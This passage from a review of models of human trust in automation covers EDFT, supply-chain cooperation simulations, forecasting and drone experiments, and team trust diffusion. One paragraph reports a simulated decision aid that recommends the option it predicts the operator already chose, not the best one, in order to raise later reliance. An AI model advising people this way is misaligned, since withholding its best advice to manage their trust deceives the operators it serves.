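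The experiment can't test EDFT's prediction that operators return to automation sooner when they can observe it while working by hand, because participants could judge each mode only by using it and capability didn't change during a 40-second run.

Another model from 2020 did not include trust. Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, simulated people who searched aerial images with one of two aids. An automated pointer appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, while a "commander" pointer was always right but took five seconds to appear. The age of the data, the number of sensors or both gave clues to whether the automated pointer would be right.

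The simulated person learns by instance-based learning, storing each trial as a memory of the clues, the choice and the result. On a new trial, it combines the results of similar memories, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones, and picks the aid it predicts will be faster. Blaha and colleagues used ACT-R's default parameter values rather than fitting them to their 16 participants, but gave the model three memories to start with.

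When people chose the automated pointer, it usually worked, and the model matched their average success rate in all four versions of the task. The model did less well when there was only one clue, passing over a working pointer more often than people did. Both the participants and the model overestimated the pointer's reliability. The same team's follow-up, *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, argues that ordinary learning and memory are enough for people to match their trust to a system's capability. If so, a model like EDFT could fit reliance well even if people have no separate mental quantity corresponding to its trust variable. But nobody in these studies ran the two models on the same task, so the results don't show which is better.

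Other researchers have used EDFT to simulate a human operator. Heintzman and Williams (2021) did so in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance* to design an aid that advises an operator on assigning tasks, for instance in a search for a missing person. Their simulated operator has no self-confidence and relies on the aid whenever preference reaches a threshold. They also added a bias that raises the operator's belief in the aid when the aid agrees with the operator and lowers it when the aid disagrees.

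The aid uses this bias to increase reliance. When it predicts that the operator will follow its advice, it recommends the best option. Otherwise, it recommends the option it predicts the operator has already chosen, to increase later reliance. This strategy raised average reliance by 3% to 28% compared with an aid that always recommended the best option. The operators' initial choices came from real people in a gambling experiment, but their reliance was entirely simulated. The result therefore shows what would happen if people behaved like the modified EDFT, but does not test whether they do. Heintzman and Williams drew the rate of belief change from a range equivalent to b₁ values of 20 to 100, so beliefs changed far more slowly than with the values of 2 and 10 that Gao and Lee had used for See's participants.

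A more recent driving model changes the structure further. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, track trust, perceived risk and mental workload. Each follows an equation of the same form, here for trust:

T(k+1) = aT(k) + bd(k) + c

The term d is 1 in a roadwork zone and 0 elsewhere. The parameter a sets the inertia, b the effect of the roadworks and c a steady trend. Each driver has personal thresholds for trust, risk and workload, and uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, risk is below its threshold or workload is above its threshold. The model has 12 parameters in total, with a, b, c and a threshold for each of the three states.

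Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each of 16 people, who drove a simulator through a city and rated the three states when they stopped at intersections. For nine people, the model's typical error was at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each of the three states. For 13, the model gave the right control mode more than 80% of the time. The model met both standards for seven people.

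The second measure is lenient, because a person who rarely switches is easy to predict. For one participant, the model predicted no switches and still scored 90%. Jeevanandam and Jain therefore also took the seven best cases, fitted the model to the first half of each drive, and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four of them but fell to between 36% and 67% for the other three. In one of the successful cases, the model predicted all three of a driver's takeovers from about five minutes of earlier driving and seven sets of ratings.

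This is a harder test than Gao and Lee gave EDFT, but it tests different ideas. The simulated car never failed, so the drives include no recovery from a fault. The model also leaves out self-confidence. It assumes that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off, which removes the feedback loop between reliance and learning. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to relax that assumption to see whether it explains why their model fitted some drivers badly.

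## Modelling several operators who affect one another

The operators in EDFT work alone, and nobody else reacts to their mistakes. In a multi-operator multi-automation system, such as a supply chain, several people each use automation and affect one another's results. A retailer's orders depend partly on how much its managers rely on their forecasting software, and those orders influence what a manufacturer produces. In *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance in a Demand Forecasting Task* (2006), Gao and Lee blame two expensive failures on overreliance on such software. Cisco wasted $2.2 billion of inventory after failing to foresee a slowdown in demand, and Nike ordered $90 million worth of shoes and ended up with a large surplus.

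### Two manufacturers and a retailer

In 2006 Gao, Lee and Yi Zhang modelled a small supply chain with two manufacturers and one retailer. Their model uses EDFT to simulate each operator's reliance on automation and an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to simulate whether the operators cooperate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or compete without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs below are the usual textbook ones, with the first player's payoff given first:

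| First player | Second player cooperates | Second player competes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Competes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns more by competing, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or competes (1 instead of 0). But if both compete, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the iterated version, the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. Cooperating can then earn a player more overall, because a player who competes in one round may lose the partner's cooperation in the next.

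Reliance on automation affects cooperation because a partner sees what an operator does but not always why. For example, a manufacturer's manager might keep relying on planning software that has developed a fault, and so ship less than the retailer expected. The retailer may conclude that the manufacturer is saving stock for a better customer, and respond by competing. The manufacturer never meant to compete, so it sees this response as unprovoked hostility. A manager who refuses to use software that works can cause the same problem.

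When two players use a simple strategy called tit for tat, one accidental move can lower what both of them earn. A player using this strategy cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move. Two such players earn 3 each per round until one competes by accident. The partner copies that move in the next round, while the first player goes back to cooperating. From then on they take turns competing, and each averages 2.5 per round. If a second accident makes both compete in the same round, they keep competing and earn 1 each per round until another accident breaks the pattern.

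Inertia makes this problem worse, because an operator who is slow to stop using failing automation, or to return to it after a repair, can act in ways that look competitive several times in a row.

In Gao, Lee and Zhang's simulations, operators cooperated more when they shared information about how well the automation was performing and how much each of them relied on it. Sharing helped most when the automation recovered from faults. The single-operator model suggests this is because an operator working by hand can't see that mode-dependent automation has recovered, but can learn this from a partner. Information about reliance presumably also helps by letting a partner attribute a short delivery to the software rather than to bad intentions.

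Real companies might not share this information so readily. A competitor could use it, and a company that wants to compete could blame its software. The simulations also depend on how people use what they are shown, which Gao and Lee examined in an experiment.

### Sharing information in a forecasting experiment

Gao and Lee asked 24 engineering students at the University of Iowa to forecast demand for a product over 75 trials. In each trial, the student looked at past demand and three outside factors that influenced it, then made an initial forecast. The student then chose one of two statistical models, saw its forecast, and entered a final forecast. The "factor model" predicted demand from the outside factors, and the "time series model" from past demand. Students earned $10 plus 25 cents for every final forecast that was at least 90% accurate.

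The factor model was more reliable when demand changed dramatically, and the time series model was more reliable when demand changed smoothly. Over five blocks of 15 trials, each model was better in two blocks. Both were unreliable in the middle block, which Gao and Lee left out of their main analysis.

Half the students also saw the forecast that another user had obtained at the end of each trial. This user was a computer program that alternated between the two models. Nobody played a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the program could neither gain from a student's choices nor respond to them. The experiment therefore tested how shared information affects reliance but did not test cooperation.

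Shared information did not significantly affect how often students chose the better model, their trust in either model, or the accuracy of their final forecasts. Students chose the better model 65.5% of the time overall.

Sharing did change how closely reliance followed trust. Gao and Lee plotted the share of students choosing the factor model against the difference between trust in that model and trust in the other, on a scale of 0 to 10. The slope was 0.06 without sharing and 0.11 with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). When trust is three points higher in the factor model, the fitted lines put the share choosing it at 72% without sharing and 87% with sharing. Following trust more closely is an improvement only if the trust is well founded, and here it often wasn't. The choice of model had almost no correlation with which model had been more accurate on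 the previous trial.

Gao and Lee also measured compliance, meaning how far students moved their final forecast towards the model's:

Compliance = (|final − initial| − |final − model|) / |model − initial|

A student who adopts the model's forecast scores 1, and one who keeps the initial forecast scores −1. If the initial forecast is 100 and the model's is 140, a final forecast of 126 scores (26 − 14)/40 = 0.3. The overall average score was also 0.3, which Gao and Lee describe as far from full compliance, although it corresponds to moving about two thirds of the way to the model's forecast.

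Sharing lowered compliance most in the first half of the experiment when demand was changing dramatically. Students also needed the most help then, since their initial forecasts were 71% accurate, compared with 82% when demand changed smoothly. Over the whole experiment, using the models raised accuracy from 77% to 86%. Always choosing the better model and adopting its forecast would have raised it to 95%.

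In interviews afterwards, students said that the failures they saw through sharing had made them realize how wrong the models could be, even though they had also seen good forecasts. Gao and Lee attribute this partly to the students' choices of model, because a student who has picked the better model and is shown a forecast from the other one will usually see a worse forecast.

The alternating program made this problem worse than a typical colleague would. It used the worse model half the time, whereas someone who chose as well as the students did would have used it about a third of the time. Unlike the program's choices, a colleague's would also give some information about which model was better. The experiment may therefore underestimate how useful sharing can be.

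Even so, the result points to a weakness in the simulations' optimistic predictions about sharing information. In EDFT, shared information about performance would move an operator's belief towards the automation's true capability. But the students saw individual successes and failures, and paid more attention to the failures. Gao and Lee conclude that sharing may help where people trust automation too much, but not where they trust it too little. They suggest combining information from several sources and showing it in context, so that one bad forecast doesn't start a cycle of falling trust and use.

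### How trust passes from one operator to another

The students saw a partner's forecasts but never heard what the partner thought of the models. In many workplaces people also hear colleagues' opinions of a machine. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, modelled how these opinions combine with a person's own experience. They represent trust as the share of a person's accumulated experience that is good:

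T = α / (α + β)

Here α is the total of good experience and β the total of bad. When a person works with a robot, each success adds s to α and each failure adds f to β. The values of s and f differ from person to person.

A colleague's opinion counts as indirect experience. If the colleague trusts the robot more than the listener does, the listener's α grows:

α(new) = α(old) + g × w × (colleague's trust − listener's trust)

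The parameter g sets the listener's general sensitivity to good reports, and w is the listener's trust in the colleague. If the colleague trusts the robot less than the listener does, β grows by a similar rule with its own sensitivity. Suppose a listener with α = 6 and β = 4, and therefore trust of 0.6, hears a rating of 0.9 from a colleague whom they trust at 0.8. With g = 5, α rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2, and trust rises to 7.2/11.2, or 0.64. With ten times as much experience (α = 60 and β = 40), the same conversation would raise trust only to 0.605. Inertia therefore grows with experience in this model but stays constant in EDFT.

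Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched images for threats, each with help from one of two drones. One drone was 90% accurate and the other 60%, and the drones were randomly assigned within each pair in each of 15 sessions. After each session, participants rated the drone they had used and shared the rating with their partner. They then rated their partner's drone and their partner.

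The model's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 when the model left out indirect experience. Some improvement was inevitable, because the full model has two more parameters per person and drone, and Guo and colleagues measured the error on the same ratings they had used to fit it. The procedure also invited people to respond to their partner's score, since they received it just before rating a drone they hadn't used. Colleagues at work may say nothing or misreport their trust, whereas the model assumes that they report it truthfully.

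A later experiment, *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), used a similar task with 64 people, some paired with a friend and others with a stranger. Trust in the drones passed between partners in both kinds of pair. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but the amount of trust in the drones that passed between partners did not differ significantly between friends and strangers.

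This doesn't fit easily with Guo and colleagues' equation, which multiplies a colleague's influence by the listener's trust in that colleague, so friends should influence each other more if all else is equal. The difference may have been too small to detect with 64 people. Or people may trust a friend in general without thinking the friend is a better judge of drones, in which case w should represent confidence in that judgement.

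### Why trust can diverge

Guo and colleagues proved that trust in their model converges after repeated interactions, but two people's trust can settle at different levels. With direct experience alone, a person's trust in a drone that succeeds 60% of the time settles at 0.6 if successes and failures count equally, but at 0.43 if failures count twice as much. If two such people talk, their trust levels move closer but remain different, because each person also keeps learning from their own experience. Early impressions matter less as experience accumulates. With direct experience alone, the long-run level depends on the drone's performance and the person's sensitivities to success and failure, so one lucky or unlucky session at the start makes no lasting difference.

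Lee's research group has explored whether early events make a lasting difference. In an experiment that Li analysed, 24 people managed a simulated system for removing carbon dioxide from a space habitat, with advice from a conversational agent called Bucky. Each person went through two cycles of three events with a reliable version of Bucky and two with an unreliable version. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 5.78 with the reliable version and 4.37 with the unreliable one. Ratings varied much more with the unreliable version, because some people's trust held steady while other people's fell sharply.

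Li compared four regression models of these ratings:

| What the model includes | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| A separate average level of trust for each person | 40% |
| The same, plus questionnaire scores for complacency and general trust in machines | 41% |
| A separate average for each person, plus Bucky's reliability and the number of cycles | 68% |
| The same, plus the combined effect of reliability and cycles, and a separate response to reliability for each person | 84% |

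Li interprets the last model as evidence for a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in a parameter of a dynamic system produces a qualitatively different pattern of behaviour. On this account, people start out slightly different, an automation failure makes them diverge, and later experience reinforces the divergence. Li compares the idea with research on accidents. People who have had one accident are more likely to have another, either because they were always accident-prone or because the first accident changed something. An employer would select different people in the first case and change how people and equipment interact in the second.

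The regressions give this account limited support. In the second cycle, trust rose slightly with the reliable version and fell with the unreliable one, as expected if experience reinforces itself. The questionnaires explained almost nothing, which is evidence against those two traits as the cause. But the step to 84% comes partly from giving each person their own response to unreliability, which describes how people diverged but not why. A stable trait that the questionnaires didn't measure could produce the same pattern. None of the four models contains a feedback loop in which trust changes behaviour and behaviour changes later experience.

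Li's participants worked separately, but Li suggested that in teams, excessive trust or distrust might spread like an infection, through conversation or through watching what others do. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (2026), Renata and Lee built an agent-based model of trust within a team, which simulates each member separately and lets the team's behaviour emerge from their interactions. The model advances from one event to the next and includes randomness. Members' trust changes through their own experience with the automation and through team conversations, in which they take turns to speak.

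Renata and Lee distinguish convergent behaviour, which reaches similar outcomes despite small disturbances, from contingent behaviour, in which small disturbances lead to different outcomes. Earlier research had assumed that trust in automation converges, but most of the studies lasted only hours or days. On a long mission into deep space, crew members' trust in automation would have much more time to diverge.

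In the simulations, teammates' trust did not settle at similar values, and Renata and Lee report that this was consistent with data from human participants. Trust could also diverge between teams. Conversation can magnify the effects of chance, even though it might be expected to even out opinions. If the crew member who has just seen a failure happens to speak first, the others may hear about it before they have much experience with the automation. They may then use it less and have fewer chances to find out that it usually works. In another crew, someone with a good experience might speak first.

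Agreement with human data makes such a process more credible, but the cause can't be identified from divergence alone. In Guo and colleagues' model, two people with different sensitivities to failure would also diverge, even if early chance events had no effect. Distinguishing the two explanations would require starting many similar teams with slightly different early experiences and following them long enough to see whether the differences last.

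For long missions, Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or shared displays of how the automation is performing. These could give every crew member the same evidence and reduce the influence of whoever speaks first. Gao and Lee's forecasting experiment suggests designing them with some care, because a debrief that focuses on failures could lead the whole crew to trust the automation too little.

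### When the automation is a partner

In all these models, whether trust or reliance is appropriate depends mainly on how well the automation performs. Erin Chiou and Lee argue that calibrating trust to performance neglects cooperation. They treat trust as part of a relationship in which the automation should also respond to the person. Li explains their idea of "responsivity" as automation detecting changes in a person's trust and adjusting to them, instead of only displaying its capability more clearly.

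Chiou's (2016) doctoral thesis, *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, which Lee supervised, distinguishes cooperation from coordination. Coordination means managing tasks that depend on one another. Cooperation also requires a willingness to put a shared goal ahead of some of one's own interests, so it involves the same tension as the Prisoner's Dilemma. An automated scheduler can be reliable at its own task and still be a poor partner if it never gives up a resource that someone else needs more.

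Chiou tested this with a simulation in which a participant and an automated agent each scheduled patients in their own hospital and could lend each other staff. Chiou made some agents more cooperative than others. When the two sides exchanged staff by making and accepting requests, participants gave more to the cooperative agent. When each side could give staff without negotiating, participants gave staff to the cooperative agent sooner. More staff also moved between the hospitals under this second arrangement, and joint scores were higher, although this compares groups from separate parts of the research.

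People thus responded to an agent's generosity as well as its competence, but EDFT can't represent generosity. Its only inputs from the automation are measures of capability, so a generous scheduler and a selfish one would earn the same trust if they did their own work equally well. Gao, Lee and Zhang's model includes cooperation, but only between people who use automation, and the automation has no interests to weigh against theirs.

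The difference matters most when goals conflict. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) observes that most research on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal. It gives the example of military units whose goals come into conflict as new information arrives. An operator in that position needs to know whose goal the automation is serving, and can't learn this from how often it has worked.
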